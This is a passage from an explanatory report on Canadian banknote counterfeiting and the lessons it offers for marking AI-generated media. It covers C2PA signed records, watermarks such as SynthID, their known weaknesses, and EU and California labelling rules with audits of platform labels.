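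Moxley and colleagues write that in the mid-1990s the government was cutting costs, fakes were few, and some observers expected debit cards to replace cash. The bank had spent 16 years and millions of dollars on the foil patch, and decided it might be cheaper to buy security products from the industry. It planned to print on a new material, a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier withdrew its offer in December 1999. The bank therefore issued a $10 note in January 2001 and a $5 note a year later on cotton paper, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the image that the plastic would have carried.

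Meanwhile an operation in Windsor, Ontario, was counterfeiting $100 notes of the older series with a convincing copy of the foil patch. It put about 63,000 into circulation, so that roughly 400 of every million $100 notes were fake, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting*. After the press reported the case, 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $100 notes. By 2004 forgers had moved on to smaller notes. The rate that year was 601 per million for the $20 and 1,292 per million for the $10, which the bank had redesigned only three years earlier.

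The annual rates and face values below come from the Bank of Canada's *2011 Annual Report*.

| Year | Fakes detected per million genuine notes | Face value (million Canadian dollars) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 396 | 12.7 | |
| 2004 | 470 | 13.0 | New $20, $50 and $100 notes; national training campaign |
| 2005 | 326 | 9.4 | Stronger $10 note |
| 2006 | 221 | 6.7 | Police break up a large Toronto ring; stronger $5 note in November |
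| 2007 | 105 | 3.3 | Launch of national police teams |
| 2008 | 76 | 6.0 | Wave of fake $100 notes |
| 2009 | 45 | 3.4 | |
| 2010 | 35 | 2.6 | |
| 2011 | 34 | 2.6 | First polymer note, in November |

The counts behind these rates are not exact. For 2004, the Bank of Canada reports 552,700 fakes passed, while the RCMP reports more than 648,000. Both sources show the same rise and fall.

### Why the rate fell

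In early 2002 the Bank of Canada adopted a strategy of better notes, public education, support for police and prosecutors, and faster removal of old notes. All four were under way by 2004, with no comparison group, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The bank's *Annual Report 2006* gave most of the credit to the new notes and to police success in dismantling counterfeiting operations, and less to stricter courts and better checking by retailers.

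The case for redesign is the strongest, largely because an earlier redesign failed. The $10 note of 2001 and the $20, $50 and $100 notes of 2004 all had new designs, and were issued in the same country with much the same police and shopkeepers. Only the 2004 notes had the holographic stripe, the watermark and the thread. Fake $10 notes surged after the first redesign, and fakes overall fell after the second, so a new picture alone was evidently not enough.

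Forgers' choice of which notes to copy supports the same conclusion. The RCMP reported in 2007 that hobbyists working at home had given up on the new notes and kept copying the older ones. Well-financed groups could still imitate the new notes, but needed more equipment and time.

Withdrawing old notes also matters, because a forger can ignore the best note in circulation and copy the worst one that shops still accept. At the end of 2006, 87% of notes in active use, excluding the $5, belonged to the new series, because the Bank of Canada and commercial banks had been withdrawing old ones. Yet more than a third of the fakes detected in 2008 copied older series, which by then made up a very small share of the notes in use, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2008* (2010). If that share was 5%, an illustrative figure, there were about ten times as many detected fakes per genuine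 old note as per genuine new one.

Old designs remain useful to forgers after the genuine notes have disappeared. In 2002 and 2003, a spate of fakes copied a series long out of circulation. The Bank of Canada counted 13,682 fake $100 notes in 2018, of which 1,248 copied a series from the 1970s. Some cashiers accept an unfamiliar old note because they have nothing to compare it with, though the RCMP thought others looked at old notes more closely for the same reason.

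Policing probably mattered too, because a few groups produced a large share of the fakes. The RCMP linked one British Columbia network to about $2.3 million of the $13 million in fakes passed or seized in 2004. It linked a Toronto ring, which police broke up in June 2006, to more than $9 million, though some of those notes may never have circulated. But claims about single cases need care. The Bank of Canada's police newsletter *Anti-Counterfeiting Connections* (2007) credits a team in Peel, near Toronto, with shutting down operations linked to over half the fake $20 and $50 notes that the RCMP received in 2005 and 2006. The RCMP linked what appears to be the same investigation to 40,000 notes, about 6% of all fakes passed in those years.

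Arrests did not always stop counterfeiters, either. Members of a Winnipeg group started again in a new place each time they got bail, until police arrested the ringleader in 2005. The RCMP set up national police teams in 2006 and launched them officially in 2007, too late to explain the fall in counterfeiting in 2005.

There is less evidence for retailer training, and it comes mainly from 2008, when forgers passed large numbers of fake $100 notes in Toronto and Montréal that copied the new striped design. The bank sent out alerts and ran extra training. Police credited many arrests to greater awareness among retailers, and the number of these fakes had fallen significantly by the end of the year. This is weak evidence because the bank was describing the results of its own programme, but the features probably could not have worked without some training, since a cashier has to tilt the note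 to see the thread change colour.

Counterfeiting may also have fallen because criminals moved to card fraud, which had grown to almost $400 million a year by 2007. The RCMP thought this a reasonable conclusion, and some criminals surely did move. But if that were the whole explanation, we would expect forgers to have abandoned old and new notes alike, whereas the hobbyists abandoned mainly the new ones. Better notes may have pushed some of them into card fraud, in which case part of the success was one crime replacing another.

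Canada's polymer notes, introduced from 2011, were rarely counterfeited at first. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* gives a rate of 0.56 fakes per million when polymer notes made up 75% of the total. New notes tend to have low counterfeiting rates in their early years, before forgers have learned to copy them. By 2018, 85% of fake $100 notes were copies of the polymer version.

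### Copiers and software that refuse

Central banks have also tried to stop office and home equipment from copying notes. The first method uses a pattern of five small circles, each about a millimetre across, which many notes carry in yellow, green or orange. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a one-page note, showed that a colour copier can find the circles with a simple filter, check their arrangement, and refuse to print. The circles show up particularly well in the blue part of the image.

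Counterfeiting with scanners and home printers required a different defence. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting with personal computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG). The resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System is built around a Digimarc watermark hidden in the note's artwork. A mark reader inside the scanner, printer or image software checks for the watermark and, if it finds one, stops the job and alerts the user, according to Currency News.

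Manufacturers joined voluntarily. The central banks gave them the code for free, and the image editor Photoshop included it from October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Confidentiality agreements kept the list of participating companies secret. The system is little trouble for companies or their customers. Honest users almost never need to scan a banknote, and the CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system doesn't noticeably affect performance or track users.

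Very little is known about whether these controls reduce counterfeiting. Fung and Shao's *Modelling the Counterfeiting of Bank Notes* (2011) found almost no empirical work on counterfeiting of any kind, because data are scarce. The controls did not end home printing. The RCMP reported in 2007 that inkjet printers made the vast majority of Canadian fakes. In 2014, a decade after the system's introduction, inkjet and toner machines still made more than 99% of the fakes passed or seized, according to the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026).

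Those figures can't show how many people tried to scan a note, got a warning and gave up, but they suggest that a determined forger could get round the controls, perhaps with an old scanner or different software. *Software detection of banknote images*, a poster by the Cambridge researcher Murdoch (2006), reported that some minor changes to an image stopped the software from recognising it.

The system appeared just as Canada's counterfeiting rate peaked, so it could have contributed to the fall. But according to Moxley and colleagues, hobbyists went on copying the older Canadian series even though it already carried both the copier pattern and a digital watermark, which suggests the effect was not large. The controls probably discouraged casual attempts, and the central banks describe the system as one layer of protection among several.

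### How forgers adapt

Cheap printing changed who could forge banknotes. According to the RCMP, counterfeiting used to need presses, engraving skills and a network of distributors, and later needed a computer, a scanner and a printer. Two groups that police investigated separately had similar images of notes on their computers, so forgers had probably begun trading the image files.

Forgers have since returned to printing presses, at least in Canada. Offset printing, which commercial printers use, accounted for under 1% of Canadian fakes in 2014 and 60% in 2025. Police seized 143,004 fakes in 2025 before anyone spent them, and people passed another 42,175, so a few large seizures could explain much of the change. Still, the number passed was 88% higher than in 2024, on provisional figures. The Bank of Canada put the 2024 rate at 9 fakes passed per million genuine notes, which suggests about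 17 for 2025 if the number of genuine notes stayed roughly the same. That is well under the bank's ceiling of 30 and far below the rates of the early 2000s. UK detections also rose in 2025 but remained well below the levels of the paper-note era, according to Retail Insight Network's *UK counterfeit banknotes hit highest level in years*.

Other forgers avoid the checks. In 2008 the Bank of Canada warned that counterfeiters look for places "where they can tell people aren't checking". The RCMP found that criminals passed more fake American money in Vancouver during the tourist season, when shops expected American dollars and looked at them less carefully. Private sales arranged online now give counterfeiters a similar opportunity. *Collectors urged to verify notes as fakes circulate*, in Canadian Coin News, describes two recent Ontario cases in which people accepted notes that looked genuine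 and learned they were fake only when a bank refused them.

Some counterfeits are made from real notes. One group in British Columbia passed "washed" American $1 bills, which a forger had cleaned and reprinted with a higher value, so the paper felt right. Prop money, also called movie money, looks genuine at first glance but carries a small label identifying it as a prop, which sellers hope will keep them out of legal trouble. Ascenzo, in *A Structural Solution to the Counterfeiting Cycle*, treats prop money as a growing complication, though he works for a banknote supplier and has an interest in the next redesign.

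### Who checks, and who pays

A single issuer decides what every new note will look like and can destroy old ones as they come back, which thousands of drug makers or camera owners can't do. Nothing comparable exists for AI media. Redesign is still slow and expensive. According to the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), polymer notes cost 23 cents each, against 10 cents for the previous series, although they last about four times as long, and businesses spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines. The bank's annual spending on currency rose from $66 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2006, when it was issuing new notes. The increase was more than four times the face value of all the fakes passed in the worst year. The bank justified the expense by the need to keep people willing to accept cash.

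Machine checks at banks matter because they do not rely on people noticing fakes. Under an ECB decision of 2010, banks and other professional cash handlers in the euro area must check notes before putting them back into circulation. False alarms are a problem here, as they are in pharmacies. *Decision (EU) 2025/2182 of the European Central Bank* (2025) lets national central banks allow handlers to run some suspect notes through a machine again, so that customers get their money sooner. Handlers must also supply the account holder's details for every suspect note, which gives investigators a lead.

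The Bank of Canada's two processing centres checked 608 million notes in 2009, according to its *Annual Report 2009*. With 1.8 billion in circulation, that is about one check per note every three years. Commercial banks hand notes in good condition straight back to customers, so the banks' own sorting has to catch most fakes.

By the time a bank finds a fake, the forger has usually spent it, and the loss falls on whoever brought it in, the person best placed to check it. The Bank of Canada says that no central bank compensates people who accept counterfeits, because compensation would encourage more counterfeiting. A shop that could exchange fakes for good money would have no reason to check for them, and a forger could take them straight to the bank.

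That incentive is stronger when fakes are more common. If 14 notes in a million are fake, accepting a €50 note unchecked costs a shop 0.07 cents on average. A cashier who earns €15 an hour is paid that much in about a sixth of a second, so checking every note by hand isn't worthwhile. During the Windsor episode, with four fakes in 10,000, accepting a $100 note cost 4 cents on average, which would have paid for about 14 seconds of checking at $10 an hour. Shops therefore have much more reason to check notes during an outbreak than between outbreaks, when machines do most of the checking.

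Under this rule, a shop with a 5% profit margin has to sell $2,000 worth of goods to make up for one fake $100 note, and many Canadian retailers refused even genuine $100 notes. The rule also tempts a person who discovers a fake to pass it on instead of reporting it, which would keep that note out of the statistics for longer.

Criminal law is supposed to remove that temptation. In Canada, making, possessing or using counterfeit money carries up to 14 years in prison, according to the RCMP's *Counterfeit Bank Notes and Documents*. Long sentences do not deter everyone. One Vancouver forger pleaded guilty to all charges and announced plans to start again after prison.

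The threat of arrest probably deters the people who spend fake notes more than the people who print them. A forger can print thousands of fakes in a hotel room, but someone has to carry each one into a shop and hand it to a cashier. Several Canadian rings recruited drug users or teenagers to do this, and others sold their notes to criminals at a discount. The RCMP concluded in 2007 that criminals' ability to distribute fakes limited the chance of another surge more than their ability to produce them did.

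## How do signed records and watermarks on AI media work, and how do they fail?

A fake banknote has to be handed over in person, but a media file can reach millions of people without that, and it can lose its marks on the way. The main ways to track where a file came from are signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. Anyone can delete a signed record. A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture or sound, but it holds little information, and software can only estimate whether it is there. A fingerprint is stored separately from the file, so nobody can strip it out, but it can match the wrong file. Using all three covers some of these gaps, but signing keys can still be stolen, and accurate labels can still mislead people.

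### What a signed record contains

In a white paper on common questions about its standard, C2PA (2025) explains how a record works. For a photograph, the steps are roughly these:

1. The camera writes several short statements about the photograph, called assertions. Two are compulsory. One lists what the camera did, such as "created", and the other contains a hash of the file.
2. The camera lists the assertions in a structure called a claim, and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the record, which the standard calls a manifest.
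3. The camera attaches a certificate. This comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms who or what holds a key. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate.
4. If the camera is online, it can also get a time stamp from a trusted outside service, which shows that the record existed at that moment.
5. Later, someone opens the photograph in a mark reader. The software hashes the file again, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list.

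C2PA's security guidance defines three grades of result. A record is well-formed if software can read it without errors. It is valid if the signature also matches and the certificate is in date and unrevoked. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list.

If the photographer then crops the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software makes a new record and lists the original photograph as an "ingredient". The record for an AI image can list the user's prompt in the same way. People can trace a file back through its versions, with a gap wherever someone used a tool that does not support the standard. The signature normally identifies the device or software. Since version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024, naming a person has been a separate and optional step.

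The hash in the record is called a hard binding because it ties the record to one exact file. If a messaging app compresses the photograph, the hash no longer matches, even though the photograph looks the same. A soft binding is a looser link, either a watermark containing an identifying number or a fingerprint. If the record is missing, software can use the soft binding to look for a copy in an online database. Soft bindings survive compression, but they can match more than one file, so they cannot show that a file is unchanged.

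### Who keeps the trust list

C2PA writes the standard, maintains the trust list and certifies products. Its participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and no government runs it (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*). The coalition used to keep an unofficial list internally. Under a certification programme it launched in 2025, any certificate authority that meets its published policy can join the trust list. Makers of cameras and software sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products follow the standard. The certificate records how secure the product is.

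Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines a product's code or tests how it behaves. C2PA says its programme allows for third-party testing, though this does not mean testing is required.

The conflict of interest looks milder than in cigarette tracing, because a camera maker does not profit from a false record. But the coalition wants many companies to adopt its standard, which gives it a reason to be lenient when certifying their products.

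### How software finds a watermark

Google DeepMind launched its SynthID watermark for AI images in August 2023 and extended it to text and video in May 2024, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that a program called the encoder slightly changes an image's pixels after a model has generated it. A matching decoder then looks for those changes. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image generator. SynthID marks sound similarly, by changing the waveform.

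The decoder usually tests for a watermark by calculating how likely an unmarked file would be to match the expected signal at least as well as the file being tested, purely by chance (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026, *From Forensics to Ecosystems*). A smaller probability, called a p-value, is stronger evidence of a watermark.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested Pixel Seal, a comparable watermark from Meta. They used it to hide a 256-bit message in each of 500 AI-generated images, and counted the watermark as present if the decoder got at least 192 bits (75%) right.

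An unmarked image should score about 50%, as 256 coin tosses would. The chance of 192 or more heads, a score of at least 75%, is about one in four quadrillion. Before marking, the 500 images averaged 50.2% and the lowest scored 41.0%, about what coin tosses would produce. After marking, they averaged 99.9% and none scored below 97.3%. Every score stayed above 90% when the images were cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

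The coin-toss calculation is idealised. On their own, the 500 clean results can only rule out a false alarm rate above roughly 0.6%, and the experiment tested only AI-generated images, not real photographs. A watermark reader that checks for many possible messages also has more chances of a false match, and with a million possible messages the odds rise to about one in four billion. Even so, accidental false alarms should be much less of a problem for image watermarks than they were for pharmacists.

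Text is harder to mark, because a program cannot change a word slightly without readers noticing. SynthID instead influences which words the model chooses, according to the business site i-scoop. In a simplified scheme, not Google's own, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model favours one half. Human writers, who do not know the key, pick words from the favoured half 50% of the time, while the model does so 60% of the time.

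| Text | Expected words from the favoured half | Chance that unmarked text does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words from the model | 60 | About 3% |
| 400 words from the model | 240 | About 0.004% |
| 400 words, half of them rewritten by a person | 220 | About 3% |

A paragraph therefore gives weak evidence, and partly rewriting a longer text can remove its advantage. Susser and colleagues add that the signal is weaker in computer code than in stories, because a programmer or model has fewer equally good ways to write the next line. Young and colleagues, the Microsoft team, left text out of most of their analysis because results for text are less reliable.

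A watermark reader also detects only the marks it was built for. Google's reader covers output from its own tools and from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Google opened this reader to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*).

Opening a watermark detector to the public helps honest users but also lets attackers test their methods against it. Central banks never let forgers near the sensors for their secret banknote features. Young and colleagues warned in January that people could use a public detector to work out how a watermark functions, and recommended adding safeguards first, such as several watermarks or separate keys. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, Google has barred bulk queries. That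 should at least slow such attempts.

### Matching files against a registry

A media fingerprint changes little or not at all when someone compresses or resizes the file. One simple method divides a picture into an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is brighter or darker than average, giving a 64-bit code. Software then reports any code in the registry that differs by at most a few bits. PhotoDNA uses fingerprint matching to find known child abuse images, and Google's Content ID uses it to find copyrighted material.

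Large registries produce false matches. If the software accepts a match when up to 10 of the 64 bits differ, two random codes will match about once in 100 million comparisons. A search of a billion registered images would then return about ten wrong ones. Real pictures resemble one another more than random codes do, so the number would be higher in practice. Longer codes help, but they take more computation and storage.

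Young and colleagues concluded that fingerprints cannot give high confidence and that a person should review possible matches. They still recommend fingerprints for investigators, who have time for that review. Fingerprints also can't link two pictures that share only one element, such as the same face against a different background.

### Four kinds of failure

Marks on media fail in four ways, and the defences against each are different.

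| Failure | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by accident | A website or app discards the record when it processes the file | Heavy editing weakens the signal |
| Removed on purpose | Anyone can delete it | Removal takes more skill, but researchers have done it |
| Forged | Someone misuses a signing key or alters an unprotected part of the file | Someone puts an AI mark on a real photograph |
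| Accurate but misleading | A trivial AI edit makes a real photograph look synthetic | The mark shows that AI was involved, but not how much |

### Lost and removed marks

C2PA acknowledges that its design offers no protection against someone removing the whole record. Even platforms that carefully keep records can't restore one that an uploader deleted on purpose.

Watermarks survive ordinary handling better than determined attacks. Nemecek and colleagues note that the winning team in a 2024 competition removed several kinds of watermark from images while keeping the quality high. Young and colleagues expect that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, will be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints.

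They also examined what happens when a company uses all three. Their study is an analysis on paper. They assumed that a company generates and signs its media on secure servers, adds a watermark, and stores the record and fingerprint. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a check could return after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and these came down to two situations:

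- The file still has its record, and everything in the record checks out.
- The record is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

In the second situation, layering helps because the watermark recovers a lost record. But both situations depend on an exact hash match. If a website has compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash will not match. Software can't tell from the mismatch whether someone compressed the file or replaced a face.

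Young and colleagues advise companies to show the public only high-confidence results. Many compressed copies would then carry no visible label, even when their watermarks were readable. Showing lower-confidence results would label more files but mislead more people. One remedy, which Young and colleagues suggest platforms explore, is to add a new record when processing an upload.

Their count of 60 combinations does not show how common each one is, and they expect most files to have no usable mark of any kind until C2PA is more widespread. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it is unsurprising that the study puts signed records first. But the exact hash in those records is a good reason to do so, because neither of the other methods can show that a file is unchanged.

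### Forged records and misused keys

Golaszewski and colleagues carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA, using mathematical models of its protocol (the rules for exchanging messages) to check what an attacker could do while everyone else follows those rules. The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a forensics company and the US National Security Agency, also tested several mark readers and reviewed the certification programme.

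They identified two security goals that C2PA claims to meet and added three that they consider essential. They concluded that it misses all five.

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects changes to the record | Yes | Mark readers accept records signed with keys known to be compromised |
| Software detects changes to the protected part of the file | Yes | The same problem |
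| The camera and the mark reader agree on the time stamp | No | Someone can replace a time stamp without the software noticing |
| Mark readers agree with one another | No | Two certified readers gave opposite verdicts on one image |
| Software detects changes to any part of the file | No | A reader displayed a false location that the researchers had put into a Pixel 10 Pro photograph |

Whether C2PA meets the first two goals depends on what counts as a failure. In February, two months before the paper, a talk notice from the same team, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), still granted that C2PA makes changes to assertions detectable. The paper counts that goal as missed because an attacker with a stolen key can sign a false record, and mark readers may accept it even after the owner has reported the theft. C2PA's own threat model assumes that attackers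 do not have the keys, although they may try to get them. The signatures work if that assumption holds, but in practice it has not always held.

Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The tools could have caught the forgery, since Nikon had already revoked the certificate.

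The problem affects more than one manufacturer. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026), the security researcher Buchanan published an AI image with a valid record identifying it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds C2PA's highest security rating.

Young and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that a key is much safer on a company's own servers than in a camera, whose owner has the device in hand and may be the attacker. They recommend keeping keys in secure hardware inside cameras and labelling records by level of security. They thought phones were easier to protect than computers, which looks optimistic given Buchanan's result. Signing everything online would not help either, since journalists and witnesses are often in places where the internet is unreliable.

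Some of the weaknesses came from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA lets cameras leave data such as location outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it later. It also makes checks for revoked certificates optional, partly because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal which files someone is viewing. C2PA forbids mark readers from downloading lists of revoked certificates, but Golaszewski and colleagues argue that allowing this would protect privacy better.

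The privacy concern is reasonable. The human rights group WITNESS has warned that records could expose people who never used AI. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, recounts the group's example of a filmmaker who anonymously sends footage to reporters, using software that asked for her name and email address when she installed it.

Records can also expire. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's white paper describes how to prevent this by adding a trusted time stamp before the certificate runs out. Someone has to remember to do this for each file, and a public archive may hold thousands.

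C2PA does not seem to have published a direct reply to the analysis. Its earlier white paper, from September 2025, defends its certificates as a technology with decades of use behind it. Golaszewski and colleagues do not dispute this, but say the faults are in how the standard combines proven parts. One of them, Neal Krawetz, is a long-standing critic of C2PA who runs a rival kind of photo-analysis service, but the team's examples are specific enough for others to check. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026. By their account, version 2.4 in April addressed none of their remaining concerns.

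### Real pictures that look fake

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for attempts to make authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph of a protest, and the tool adds an accurate record that AI modified it. If a website reduces this record to a label reading "AI", viewers may dismiss the protest as invented, even though no one has forged anything and every part of the system has worked as intended.

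The study proposes showing more detail, such as a small copy of the original photograph and the area that changed, so that people could judge for themselves whether the edit mattered. This seems right in principle, but the study did not test it on users, and somebody scrolling quickly may see only the label.

A photographer can also protect a picture in advance by signing the original. Young and colleagues call this the only trustworthy defence against a claim that a real image is fake. It would work best with a shared public store of records where anyone could find the earlier version, but no such store exists yet.

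An AI image can pass as human work in a similar way. Nemecek and colleagues gave each of their 500 watermarked images a record that described an edit in a photo program and left out the AI origin, which C2PA's rules do not require signers to disclose. All 500 records had valid signatures, and all 500 watermarks still showed that the images were synthetic. When the researchers submitted one image to the public Content Credentials checking site, the site presented it as human-edited. The site warned only that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

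The researchers then compared the two marks on each image and flagged those whose watermark indicated AI but whose signed record did not. This check made no mistakes across 3,500 test files, including compressed and cropped versions. The files were easy to check because the researchers had added both marks themselves and knew which watermark to look for. The test included no signed photographs from real cameras, so it can't show how often the check would wrongly flag a photographer's work. Using an AI tool for a small repair to a photograph might well trigger the check.

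The experiment also used a research certificate, so it did not show that a trusted company's software would sign such a record, although Nemecek and colleagues argue that ordinary editing could produce one. They knew of no tool in use that compared the two marks. Any company that already has both kinds of reader could compare them at little extra cost.

### What supporters reply

C2PA answers much of this by saying that its records were never meant to establish truth. Its white paper calls the standard "not a cure-all for misinformation", and the coalition presents records as an addition to fact-checking, forensic analysis and media literacy. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, makes a similar case for Truepic, a company that sells image authentication. He concedes that authentication is not a complete solution, but argues that it gives AI systems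 a firmer basis for decisions such as insurance claims, where a false photograph can cost money.

This is a fair reply to anyone who blames C2PA for a false caption on a real photograph, but a weaker one to Golaszewski and colleagues, whose complaints are mostly about origin and time, the two things that records are supposed to establish. They also say that promotional material for C2PA has sometimes overstated what the standard does. If so, its supporters are partly responsible for the high expectations.

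Supporters add that layers cover one another's gaps. The Microsoft analysis backs this up for lost records, as long as the file is unchanged. Layers help with misleading records only if software compares them. They do little against a stolen camera key when the AI image has no watermark, because the false record is then the only mark on the file. In that case, the main protection is for the manufacturer to revoke the certificate and for mark readers to check for revocation, much as a pharmacist's scan checks whether a pack's number is still active.

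## How much AI media is marked and labelled, and who enforces it?

A mark on AI media helps viewers only if the generator adds it and the platform reads it and shows a label. In a March 2026 test of five social networks, the best two labelled 67% of the AI images and videos that a journalist posted, and the worst labelled about one in seven. EU and California laws requiring marks did not apply until that August, so the test mostly shows what companies did voluntarily. China started earlier and has punished thousands of account holders, but its regulator's figures cover penalties, not the share of AI content that is labelled.

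### Duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who make AI systems, to put machine-readable marks in the images, sound, video and text those systems produce. Deployers, who use AI systems in their work, must visibly label deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

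Article 50 does not require people who use AI privately to label deepfakes they make and post for fun, because they are not deployers. The generator's hidden mark may then be the only one on the file.

The EU rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Output from before August needs no mark, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Nobody can withdraw the unmarked AI pictures of earlier years the way a central bank can withdraw old banknotes.

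The code of practice, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to compliance. Companies that sign its section for providers agree to add signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark to their output. Fingerprinting or logging the output is optional. The code does not mention C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology fits the code's description of the metadata. Signatories also agree to keep any marks they find in files that users feed into their systems, to forbid users from removing marks, and to offer a free tool for reading them. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 50 and convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate.

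California's plan is broader. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the AI Transparency Act, describes three steps: label all AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and show the labels prominently online. The legislature postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and rewrote the Act through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. The bill removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers any generator that the public in California can use, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

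| Who | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI generators | Machine-readable marks, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for existing ones | Hidden marks and a free mark reader, since 2 August 2026 |
| Organisations that publish AI media | Visible labels on deepfakes and some text | No duty |
| Large platforms | No duty to read or show other companies' marks | Read and show standard marks, and not knowingly strip them, from 1 January 2027 |
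| Websites that offer AI models for download | No separate duty | Not knowingly offer models that add no marks, from 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras and phones | No duty | Hidden marks by default, in devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |

The camera rule will take years to have much effect. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* exempts devices produced before 2028, which people will keep using, and requires manufacturers to comply only as far as is technically feasible.

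### Who signed the code

In September 2026, the European Commission's list (2026) showed 95 signatures for the provider section of the code and 192 for the section on visible labels. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral had signed as providers.

The number of signatories to the EU AI Act Code of Practice is a poor guide to how much AI media they produce. Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council signed as providers, while Midjourney, xAI, Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Runway, ByteDance and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno were missing from the list. A company missing from the list may still mark its media. Adobe is one of C2PA's main backers, and Google lists Apple and ElevenLabs among its partners for the SynthID watermark (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

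Open-weight models are harder to cover because anyone can download their parameters and run a copy on their own computer. Black Forest Labs, Mistral and Meta, which have all published such models, signed the code, but Stability AI, Alibaba and Tencent did not. Signing binds the developer, not the people who use its models. If the watermark comes from a separate program that runs after the model, as SynthID's does for images, someone with a downloaded copy can leave that program out.

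California relies mainly on its rule for download sites. The Act also requires a developer who discovers that an identifiable licensee has altered a model so that it no longer complies to end the licence or warn the licensee within 72 hours (amended text published by CalMatters, 2026). But the developer has no duty to look for such changes, so a person who removes the marking step at home is unlikely to be contacted.

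### Posting AI files to see what happens

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has audited AI labels on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube twice. In October 2025 it reported that the platforms had labelled 169 (33%) of the 516 posts containing AI images and videos that it had published over three weeks. Pinterest labelled the most, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label media from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only what users had made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and called labelling a work in progress.

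For the second audit, in March 2026, a journalist at Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, partly because Google was attaching signed records more consistently. A different mix of generators in the two audits may also account for much of the improvement.

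IPTC (2026) explains why by comparing the marks each generator writes with the marks each platform reads. OpenAI and Google put signed C2PA records in their files but use different versions of the standard. Meta writes an ordinary metadata tag instead.

| Platform | OpenAI's signed record | Google's signed record | Meta's ordinary tag | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read | Read | Not read | 67% |
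| Pinterest | Read | Not read | Read | 67% |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Read in some cases | 14% |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, and each scored 67%. LinkedIn would have scored 100% if the journalist had used only OpenAI's tools, and zero with only Meta's. The share of AI media that LinkedIn labels in general depends on which generators people use, so posting more files would not have made 67% a better estimate of it.

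YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, and apparently little or nothing from Meta. If each generator supplied a third of the files there too, YouTube's score of about half implies that it labelled only about half of the files from Google, its parent company.

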